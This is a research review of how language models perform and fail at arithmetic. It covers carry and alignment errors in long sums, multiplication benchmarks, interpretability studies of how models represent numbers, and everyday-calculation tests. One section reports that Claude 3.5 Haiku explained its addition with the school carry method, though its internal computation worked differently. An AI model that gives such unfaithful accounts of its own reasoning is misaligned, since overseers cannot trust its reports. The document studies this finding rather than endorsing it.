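| Close carry, invented | The thousands come to 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, but a carry goes to the next column anyway | 689,011 |

The program labels an error a misalignment only if the first six digits of the answer match the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this check about 0.002% of the time. It labels an error a close-carry error only if the first wrong digit from the left is one too low when the column to its right sums to 10, or one too high when that column sums to 9. In these borderline cases, a difference of one in the column's sum decides whether there is a carry.

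The two types together account for 92.4% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% from Claude Opus 4.1, 77.5% from GPT-4o, 62.9% from GPT-5, 60.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.6% from Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. The remaining errors include runaway answers, some of them thousands of digits long.

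Users can notice misalignment errors more easily than close-carry errors. A misaligned answer is often about ten times too large and has hardly a correct digit. A close-carry error can leave all the other digits correct. The answer 678,011 is only 0.15% too low, so it looks plausible and would pass any test with a 5% tolerance.

#### A pattern of three digits

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, most clearly for long numbers. The cause is probably its tokenizer, which splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. A 60-digit number fills exactly 20 tokens, while a 61-digit number needs an extra token for its last digit.

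Bie and colleagues looked for this pattern in other models using a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each interval. Misalignment errors repeated every three digits in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all appear to use three-digit tokens, but not in the Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize numbers digit by digit.

The size of the shift also fits this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often misaligned the numbers by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, so the typical shift was one full token in each case. The models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so single digits are not the safer choice. Longer tokens may help if they are all the same length.

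#### Testing whether errors are independent

Close carries allow an unusually clean test of the p^n model because a program can count them in advance. About a fifth of the columns in a random addition are close carries. Bie and colleagues selected the problems with exactly 15 close carries, which were typically about 75 digits long. For each language model, they chose an error rate q so that (1 − q)^15 matched the model's success rate on these problems.

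This match alone proves nothing, since they chose q to produce it. But the p^n model also predicts where the first error occurs. The chance of exactly i correct close carries before the first mistake is q(1 − q)^i. If q were 5%, for example, 46% of the sums would be correct, 5% would fail at the first close carry, and 2.4% would fail at the fifteenth. If the risk grew along the number, as it did in the running totals, more first errors would come late.

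The observed positions were close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. At the end of the number, several models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts. Models are generally more accurate on the lowest digits.

So the p^n model describes close-carry errors fairly well, though Bie and colleagues included only sums that were correct or had this kind of error. The model does not fit misalignment, where a single mistake affects all the columns.

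### Multiplying

Long multiplication takes many more steps than addition. Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires nine single-digit products, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers requires 400. These products then have to be added up.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test. The version of ChatGPT available then multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy dropped to almost zero as the numbers approached five digits.

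Dziri and colleagues tested whether more training would help by training GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples showed every step. In two runs, one costing $50,000, they continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, but this made no difference.

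Wrong answers often had the correct first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can learn to get both right without doing the whole multiplication. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from training rather than applying a general procedure. They also argued mathematically that errors accumulate exponentially in such tasks, and suggested that transformers, the type of network behind these models, might be inherently limited.

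Small models that answer immediately still behave much like this. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters in *Close enough?*, using 16,991 multiplications of up to three by four digits and limiting output to ten tokens. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%. It fell as the number of carries rose, except on the largest problems, where there were too few without carries to allow a comparison.

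When one of these models, Qwen3.5-2B, gave a wrong answer, it was off by an average of only 1.1%. When the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random guesses. For example, the model might write a 6 or a 2 in place of a 4, but seldom a 5. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one, as in a close-carry error. The odd-even pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it does not hold for language models in general.

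### The same problems in late 2026

The best models of late 2026 no longer fail at these lengths when they are allowed to reason. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten models on 220 problems, with 20 at each length. The problems were sums of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 digits, and products of two numbers with 2 to 20 digits each. The eight models in the table below ran with high reasoning settings and a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply.

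GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits. They also got every sum of up to 100 digits right, which covers the full range Bie and colleagues tested. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

| Model | Correct out of 220 | Ran out of tokens | Finished, but wrong or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | 0 | 4 |
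| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 199 | 17 | 4 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 168 | 48 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 156 | 18 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 152 | 63 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 149 | 68 | 3 |

Most of the difference between these models comes from running out of tokens. Apart from Gemma 4 31B, each model finished with a wrong or missing answer only three to five times. This does not mean that they all calculate equally well, because a model that runs out of tokens has fewer chances to give a wrong answer. For a user, a finished wrong answer is worse than a reply that breaks off. All seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were finished wrong answers, well within the token limit, and they differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

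These results show that language models can learn to multiply numbers longer than a few digits. A model that multiplies 20-digit numbers correctly in 20 out of 20 trials plausibly has a true success rate of at least about 86%. If it multiplies digit by digit, even an 86% success rate would require more than 99.9% accuracy on each of the 400 single-digit products.

These results do not show how much of the progress since Bie and colleagues' test comes from better models, because Mohsenvand asked for the exact integer and allowed long reasoning, while Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so a gap of one or two problems, such as that between 217 and 216, does not show that one model is more accurate than another.

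Mohsenvand's own system got all 220 right. It is a small model that reads three cells of a written calculation at a time and fills in the next digit and carry, while an ordinary program moves it across the page. The model never reads its earlier steps, so only 2,446 different inputs can occur. Mohsenvand checked them all and proved that this guarantees the model's steps are correct at any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. A second proof shows that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee for a model that reads its earlier steps, as ordinary written reasoning requires, so such a model's perfect score at 100 digits cannot rule out errors at 300.

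### Following a long list of instructions

In all of these additions and multiplications, the model has to divide the work into steps itself. For *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues wrote the steps out. Each problem gives two numbers, S1 and S2, and a list of instructions that combine earlier values into new ones. In one of the shortest problems, S1 is 8 and S2 is 7:

- S3 = S1 + S2
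- S4 = S3 − S2
- S5 = S4 − S2
- S6 = S4 − S2
- S7 = S2 + S5

The new values are 15, 8, 1, 1 and 8, so the answer is 8. Mistral-7B began its reply with the answer 12. It then listed every value correctly, down to S7 = 8, but again gave 12 as the final result.

Panda and colleagues gave 55,000 such problems to 15 open-weight models, with lists of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Across all lengths, the models' accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 60.0% for gpt-oss-120b.

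*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cautions that a decline like this doesn't prove that something special goes wrong in long tasks, because ordinary compounding of errors also lowers success on longer tasks, even if no single step becomes harder. Here, though, compounding at a constant rate would have lowered accuracy much further. An accuracy of 63% at 5 steps implies about 91% per step. At that rate, accuracy at 95 steps would be about 0.01% (0.91^95), but it was actually 20%.

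The most likely explanation is that the average combines easy and hard cases. If a quarter of the cases had an accuracy of 99.8% per step and the rest 87.4%, overall accuracy would be 63% at 5 steps and 21% at 95. The hard cases fail early, and the easy ones keep the average up. The models and the problems did differ this much. Accuracy was almost 35 percentage points higher on lists of only additions or only subtractions than on lists of multiplications or divisions. Such an average therefore cannot show whether any one model's errors are independent.

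Average accuracy fell by 23.85 points when a step could use any of the last seven values instead of only the latest one. This figure may overstate the effect of using earlier values, because all the problems that allowed them mixed the four operations, while the basic set also included problems with only one type of operation. Mixing operations lowered accuracy by 22 points on its own, so it explains part of the drop if the comparison used the whole basic set. But most models also got steadily worse as the number of values a step could draw on grew from two to seven, which mixing cannot explain.

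The models often did not finish the list. Replies with too few steps and replies with no readable answer were both more common at 95 steps than at 5. These failures count as wrong answers, but they are not arithmetic errors.

The models almost never corrected an answer once they had given it. Some replies contained several marked answers, so Panda and colleagues calculated accuracy twice, once using only the first answer and once accepting a correct answer anywhere in the reply. The two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points, or about one problem in 3,000. This supports the assumption that errors are permanent, but only for finished answers, because a reply still counted as correct if the model fixed a mistake in its working before giving its first answer.

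The prompt and the choice of models probably both lowered the scores. The prompt told the models to show every step but also to output only the marked answer. A model that followed the second instruction couldn't write out its working, and Mistral-7B's reply looks like an attempt to follow both. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, so their results don't show how well GPT-5, which added 2,176 numbers in one reply in a test by Sinha and colleagues, would have done on these lists.

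The grading is also a problem, because an answer had to match the reference after both were rounded to three decimal places. That is reasonable for a number like 8.125, but the median result of the multiplication lists was about 6 × 10^31, and the largest exceeded 10^190. At that size, matching to three decimal places requires far more correct digits than any practical calculation needs. The reference program also keeps only about 16 significant digits when the inputs are decimals, so a model could multiply them exactly and still fail to match. For very small results, the rule was too lenient. Some divisions gave values as small as 10^−44, which round to 0.000, so any other tiny number would have passed as correct.

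## What happens inside a model when it adds and multiplies

A model's answers show which digits it gets wrong, but not how it produces each digit. To learn how, researchers record the numbers the model computes between reading a problem and writing a token, and sometimes change them. Most of these studies use small open models that answer a single sum or product without written reasoning.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

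A transformer is a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it holds a long list of numbers called the activation vector, and each layer updates this vector by adding another vector to it. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention copies information between positions, for instance from the two numbers in a sum to the equals sign. The MLP works on each position separately and contains thousands of small units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token it could write next.

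A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one quantity from these vectors. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read the answer to problems such as 226 − 68 from every layer and position of Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. The probes were accurate only at the final position, and only from about the middle of the model's 32 layers onwards.

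A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers change values inside the model to see whether its answer changes. Nikankin and colleagues recorded what one layer computed for a problem such as 21 + 17 and inserted it while the model was processing 226 − 68. If the model then becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that layer contributes to the answer. Researchers can also switch off a neuron by setting its value to zero.

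Both methods require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers mostly work with open models. The methods are also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the results from the company's tools for a prompt of tens of words, and the tools capture only a fraction of the computation. The studies below therefore trace one sum or product at a time. None traces a calculation like the 78th power in the deposit problem through a whole worked solution.

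### Numbers as waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. Every number in these problems, including the answer, is a single token.

They then looked at how much each layer raised the score of each possible answer. For 15 + 93, some parts of the model raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8.

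These patterns are waves along the number line. A wave with a period of 2 peaks at every even number, and one with a period of 10 can peak at 98, 108 and 118. A wave with a period of 520 has a single broad peak somewhere near 108. When the model adds the waves together, the total is highest at 108. The long wave's peak can be imprecise as long as the wave is higher at 108 than at 98 and 118, because the short waves already rule out the numbers in between.

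Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by removing them from one part of the model at a time. Short waves here have a period of about 10 or less.

| What they removed | Accuracy | Typical new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | |
| Long waves from the MLPs | 35.9% | Off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit correct |
| Short waves from attention | 78.4% | Off by less than 6 |
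| Long waves from attention | 99.1% | |
| Short waves from the MLPs | 98.1% | |

In this model, the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum, while attention contributes most to determining the last digit, and either can fail while the other still works.

The short waves come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network only on additions, it developed no short waves and got 94.4% of sums right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% with the same training. But when they gave it the number representations of a model already trained on text, it got every test sum right in all five runs.

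The researchers could not look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but every wrong sum from these models was off by a multiple of 10. This is consistent with the models getting the last digit right but estimating the size of the sum poorly. The evidence is weak, though, because forgetting to carry from the units to the tens also makes a sum exactly 10 too low.

### A helix that turns

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a way for a model to add with such waves. They tested three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number a by the number itself and by its position on four circles:

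a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the circle with T = 10, adding one to a number turns its position by 36°, so the position repeats after ten steps and encodes only the number's last digit. Combining a straight line with a circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. Take 36 + 59:

- On the circle with T = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5.
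- On the circle with T = 100, each step is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Together they make 342°, the position of 95.

The second circle alone would give the answer only if the model read angles very precisely, because neighbouring numbers are just 3.6° apart there. On the smaller circle they are 36° apart, so an error that would turn 95 into 94 on the second circle does no harm. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well a model could do without circles by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and adding positions along it. The line fitted almost perfectly, but this method got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

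GPT-J has 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number, then inserted the vector for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-component helix raised it by 7.21, while a general-purpose nine-component summary raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J needs for addition. It works less well for multiplication by 1.5, where it raised the score by 5.16 and the general-purpose summary raised it by 6.65.

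Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the two helices using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not find this step inside it. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models with 98.0% of sums correct, than in GPT-J (80.5%) and Pythia (77.2%).

Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If forgotten carries caused the low answers, those answers should be more common when the units digits sum to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such difference. They attribute the errors to the model's scores for possible answers, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the correct sum have the scores closest to its own. GPT-J writes the whole sum as one token, so it does not have to carry between written digits.

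### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues describe a less orderly process. They studied how individual neurons contribute to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In the second half of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular last digit. When the model computes 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the scores of several numbers, and 158 gets the highest total without any single neuron working out the answer.

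Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one such rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because other rules also supported the correct answer.

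The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they raised the score of the correct answer slightly less. Both the difference and the sample are small. If the finding holds up, arithmetic errors often occur when a wrong number scores slightly higher than the correct one.

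#### Where the accounts agree and where they compete

Waves and rules are partly two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 8 follows a wave with a period of 10, and a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 needs only a rough estimate of size. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas made of waves and a straight line, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

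The researchers disagree about whether the model uses a single procedure. In the helix account, the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues see a loose collection of memorised rules and regard waves as only part of it. Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But the tasks differed, since the helix account covers sums of numbers below 100, while the rules also cover three other operations. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation matter only for that operation.

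For small sums in GPT-J, the helix account is more convincing, because it predicts what the vectors should look like and the interventions mostly confirm this. The rules account covers more but is harder to disprove. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule from patterns they could recognise, and they acknowledge that this choice may reflect human habits of thought. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the helix may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

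A smaller conflict concerns which part of the model does the arithmetic. In GPT-2-XL, attention mainly determines the last digit, while in GPT-J it mainly moves numbers between token positions and the MLPs add them. Either the two models learned different methods, or the extra training on sums changed how GPT-2-XL adds.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic studied the same kind of sum in one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model answers 36 + 59 without writing any steps, it uses two pathways in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them, 95, ends in 5.

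The removal tests showed the same division of labour in GPT-2-XL, a far older and simpler model. This division is consistent with both the helix and the rules, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the units, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The model gave its description after the answer, so the description could not have helped produce the answer. A model can, however, use columns and carries that it writes out before answering. One explanation of one sum is also too little evidence to judge how far written explanations can be trusted in general.

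### A carry with decimals

GPT-J and Llama write a small sum as one token. Models that write one digit at a time face the problem from the first section, where the first digit can depend on carries from columns the model has not written yet. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how such a model handles carries. They asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems and to output only the answer.

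One of their smaller examples is 123 + 392 + 136. The columns sum to 5, 14 and 11. To write the first digit of the answer, the model needs the 5 and the carry from the two columns to its right. Wen and colleagues define a quantity called the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the column after that, and so on. In the example, Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651. The potential is the total of everything to the right (23 + 92 + 36 = 151) divided by 100.

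Their hypothesis is that the model estimates Φ as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. The estimate is slightly off, by an amount that they treat as random noise ε with a normal distribution:

estimated carry = whole-number part of (Φ + ε).

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the potential is 0.95. The correct carry is 0, but if the noise is above 0.05, the estimate passes 1 and the model carries 1. Since 0.05 is half a standard deviation, this happens about 31% of the time. With a potential of 0.5, the carry is wrong only if the noise reaches five standard deviations in either direction, which happens less than once in a million cases.

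In general, if δ is the decimal part of Φ and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value is more than z standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers carries that are too low, and the second covers carries that are too high. Wen and colleagues estimated σ by fitting this formula to the model's errors, and found that it grows quickly as the model has to add more numbers at once. The last two columns follow from the formula.

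| Noise (σ) | Where the value comes from | Wrong carry at Φ = 0.95 | Wrong carry at Φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Fitted to sums of three numbers | 16% | practically never |
| 0.10 | The illustration above | 31% | 0.00006% |
| 0.12 | Fitted to sums of four numbers | 34% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | Fitted to sums of five numbers | 42% | 4.6% |

As predicted, errors in sums of three numbers were frequent where Φ was close to 1 or 2 and rare around 1.5. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80), and for at least 70% in two other models, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. In a sample of 705 wrong digits, 93% were off by one, as a carry error of one would produce.

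Large commercial models make mistakes on long sums at close carries, which are exactly the columns where the potential lies between 0.9 and 1.1. These models may therefore use the same mechanism, but nobody has confirmed this by looking inside them.

"Noise" here means the variation in the estimate's error from one problem to the next. Qwen3-4B always wrote its most probable token, so repeating a problem under the same settings would produce the same wrong digit, and averaging the answers would not remove the error.

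Wen and colleagues also studied small transformers trained only to add. A partly trained one made the same errors near whole numbers, but in a fully trained one, the activation vectors for different digits formed more clearly separated groups. This suggests that enough training can make the carry less ambiguous.

### Reading the correct digit behind a wrong one

If the model correctly represents the column sum but has a slightly wrong potential, much of the correct calculation should still be present when it writes a wrong digit. Wen and colleagues used probes to look for this calculation. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, probes could decode the column sum and the carry from about layer 24 onward, but the digit did not show up in the model's token scores until about layer 30.

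A probe on the model's last layer identified the digit the model was about to write 98.8% of the time and the correct digit 94.9% of the time. The second figure is high partly because the two digits are the same whenever the model is right. In a stricter test, replacing the model's digit with the probe's prediction of the correct digit fixed 31.7% of the wrong digits. This kind of probe can therefore find the correct digit when the model is writing a wrong one, but only in about a third of cases.

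The column sum is easier to recover. A probe picked the right column sum out of 28 possible values 89% of the time on a set in which half of the model's digits were wrong, so most errors come from the carry.

Wen and colleagues used this to build a correction method. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum and another estimates the potential. A program then checks whether the model's digit matches the column sum plus a plausible carry, and recalculates the digit if it doesn't. For an estimated potential of 1.95, a tolerance of 0.1 makes both 1 and 2 plausible carries, while only 1 is plausible with no tolerance.

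| Method | Digits correct | Wrong digits repaired | Correct digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3% | | |
| Use the probe's reading of the correct digit | 89.1% | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| Check against sum and carry, no tolerance | 87.3% | 44.4% | 94.1% |
| Check against sum and carry, tolerance 0.1 | 89.6% | 30.5% | 98.1% |

The correction modestly raised the share of completely correct sums, from 28.1% to 32.4%. In Qwen3-8B, the share rose only from 56.3% to 57.1%. When the program used the true carry instead of the estimated one, 96.0% of Qwen3-4B's digits were correct, compared with 90.5% when it used the true column sum. This again suggests that the carry is the main problem. Telling the model in words that a step looked wrong and asking it to redo the step repaired only 0.08% of wrong digits.

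To test whether the potential determines the digit, which probes alone cannot show, Wen and colleagues pushed the activation vector along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. A push toward 2 changes the digit from 4 to 5. In one problem with a potential of 1.96, the model had wrongly written 5, and a push of about 0.1 toward 1 corrected it to 4. In another, with a potential of 1.62, the model had correctly written 4, and changing it to 5 took a push of about 0.5 toward 2. This is what the account predicts, though the detailed comparison covers only four examples.

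### Does the account hold for multiplication?

Long multiplication ends with an addition, so noisy carries might explain its errors too. Bolton and colleagues tested this on their 16,991 multiplications. They calculated the carry potential for every two-digit by two-digit problem and fitted the formula to Qwen3.5-2B's errors.

The formula did not fit the error rates. Its R² was −1.74, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is what a flat line at the average error rate would achieve, so it did worse than the flat line. Errors did not gather near whole numbers or become rare in between.

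One likely reason is that multiplication can produce larger carries. When a model adds three numbers, the potential stays below 3. For 99 × 99, the units column contains 81 and the tens column contains 81 + 81 = 162, so the potential at the hundreds is 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01. The model also has to compute the products before adding them, and it can make errors in that step that are unrelated to carrying.

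The wrong digits give a stronger reason to look for another cause. A carry that is one too high or too low always changes whether a digit is odd or even. But most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits were still correctly odd or even, as described earlier, so carry errors of one can explain at most 7.3% of them. Noisy carries remain a plausible explanation in the highest columns, where 64% to 85% of the errors were off by one.

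Waves could explain the tens digits. If the wave with a period of 2 survives while the other short waves are weak or shifted, the model's activations will indicate that a digit is even but not which even digit it is. Bolton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they looked only at answers, not activations. It is also unclear why only the Qwen models show the pattern. Llama did not show it even when its digits were separated with spaces so that it read them one at a time, as Qwen does. Llama and Gemma both got less than 30% of the problems right, so they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to show.

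Whatever the cause, the wrong products look believable. Qwen3.5-2B's average error of 1.1% is consistent with estimating the size of the product well but getting a middle digit wrong. Suppose a model writes 47 × 83 = 3,941, when the correct product is 3,901. A person who checked the answer by rounding to 50 × 80 = 4,000 and noting that 7 × 3 ends in 1 would not catch the error.

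## Everyday, financial and medical calculations

People ask chatbots about savings, credit cards and doses far more often than they ask them to multiply two 20-digit numbers. To answer a question about savings or a dose, the model has to choose a formula and find the inputs before it can calculate. A single score on such questions combines these skills, so finding out how many of the errors are arithmetic takes further analysis.

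### The ORCA test

The deposit question comes from the ORCA test, which has 500 questions. Most of its authors work for Omni Calculator, a website of calculators, and one of the site's calculators supplies the expected answer to each question. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the result. In October 2025, Herambourg and colleagues tested the free versions of five chatbots through their public interfaces. They left out the most trivial questions, so the scores don't show how often chatbots fail on everyday sums in general.

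| Subject (number of questions) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects (500) | 49.4% | 45.2% | 52.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics and conversions (147) | 66.7% | 59.9% | 74.1% | 76.9% | 83.0% |
| Statistics and probability (31) | 61.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Finance and economics (43) | 44.2% | 41.9% | 48.8% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
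| Engineering and construction (27) | 51.9% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Health and sport (67) | 44.8% | 50.7% | 47.8% | 55.2% | 46.3% |
| Biology and chemistry (57) | 40.4% | 40.4% | 10.5% | 61.4% | 50.9% |
| Physics (128) | 34.4% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 43.8% | 43.0% |

Herambourg and colleagues attributed 34.7% of the wrong answers to rounding or precision errors, 33.4% to calculation errors, 13.4% to a wrong formula or method, 11.8% to a wrong assumption and 4.7% to misused inputs. The chatbots were wrong 45.5% of the time on average, so about 16% of all answers had a rounding or precision error and about 15% had a calculation error.

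Some of the calculation errors are beyond dispute. One question is about the chance of matching five numbers in a lottery that draws 6 balls from 76. Of the 218,618,940 possible draws, 6 × 70 = 420 share exactly five numbers with a given ticket, so the chance is 1 in 520,521. ChatGPT-5 answered 1 in 401,397. Omni Calculator's *The ORCA Benchmark Evaluates How Well AIs Deal with Everyday Math* gives another example, in which Gemini had to divide 987,654,321 by 12,345,689. It got one digit of the remainder wrong, writing 12,334,890 instead of 12,344,890.

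The exact-match rule makes the rounding errors harder to judge. Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 but reported 31.8 instead of 31.9, an error unlikely to change what anyone does. If all the rounding errors had counted as correct, the average score would have been about 70% instead of 54%, and Grok 4 would have overtaken Gemini for first place, with about 77% against 74%.

### The second run

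Omni Calculator's *Gemini Scores Ahead in New ORCA Benchmark, Outpacing ChatGPT Accuracy* reports a second run of the benchmark, from early 2026, with four free chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly. ChatGPT-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V3.2 scored a few points higher than their predecessors, while Grok 4.1 scored slightly lower than its own. Omni did not retest Claude because its free model had not changed.

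Gemini's accuracy rose from 83% to 93% in mathematics and conversions and from 43% to 56% in physics. It fell only in engineering and construction, from 74% to 70%, a difference of one answer out of 27.

Calculation errors also rose from 33% to 40% of all mistakes, while rounding errors fell from 35% to 26%. The share of calculation errors can rise without the chatbots calculating worse. If rounding errors had become rarer and all other errors had stayed as common as before, that share would still have risen to about 38%. Gemini made 15% fewer calculation errors than in the first run, and ChatGPT made 12% more.

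Omni Calculator also repeated questions to see whether the answers changed. Among the questions that a chatbot got wrong both times, the second answer differed from the first in 69% of cases for DeepSeek, 65% for ChatGPT, 55% for Grok and 46% for Gemini. Asking twice can therefore expose an error if the answers differ, but matching answers are little proof that the number is right. When Gemini was wrong both times, it repeated the same number in more than half of cases.

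A number that changes between attempts suggests a slip, while one that stays the same suggests that the model consistently misreads the problem or uses a different convention. Omni does not say whether both attempts used the same version of each model, so an update may explain some of the changes.

### Checking the expected answers

One question in the second run is about the sample size needed to estimate a proportion of 0.78 to within 0.5 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The usual formula is

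n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²,

where p is 0.78, E is 0.005 and z is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that cover 99% of a normal distribution. With z = 2.575829, n comes to 45,541.9, which rounds up to the expected 45,542. Many textbooks print z as 2.576, which gives 45,548. Grok gave that answer, and Omni marked it wrong. Even z = 2.5758 would have failed, because it gives 45,541.

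Sample sizes of 45,542 and 45,548 differ by 0.013%, and the larger one also achieves the required precision. Rounding the proportion to 0.78 matters far more, because the true value could be anywhere between 0.775 and 0.785, and the required sample varies from about 46,300 to 44,800 across that range.

Another question from the second run requires an answer to seven significant figures. An object starts at 400 miles per second and accelerates at 21.3 g for two hours, where g is the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface. The expected distance is 6,244,236 miles, and ChatGPT's answer was more than 2,000 miles short. Rounding g from 9.80665 to 9.8 metres per second squared would make the answer 2,281 miles too low, which may explain the error.

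In the retirement question, a 35-year-old has $40,000, saves $500 a month until 67 and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. The expected total is $1,009,919.76, but Grok 4 answered $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the error to Grok's slip in calculating 40,000 × 1.07^32, but that slip accounts for about $48 of the $46,291.62 difference.

The two totals differ because of when the savings go in. Omni's calculator treats the monthly deposits as a single payment of $6,000 at the end of each year:

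40,000 × 1.07^32 + 6,000 × (1.07^32 − 1) / 0.07 = $1,009,919.76.

If the $6,000 goes in at the start of each year, the second term is 7% larger and the total is $1,056,211.38, which matches Grok's answer to the cent. The saver in the question deposits $500 a month. If each deposit goes in at the end of the month and earns interest from then on, at a monthly rate equivalent to 7% a year, the total is about $1,030,900, between the totals for start-of-year and end-of-year deposits.

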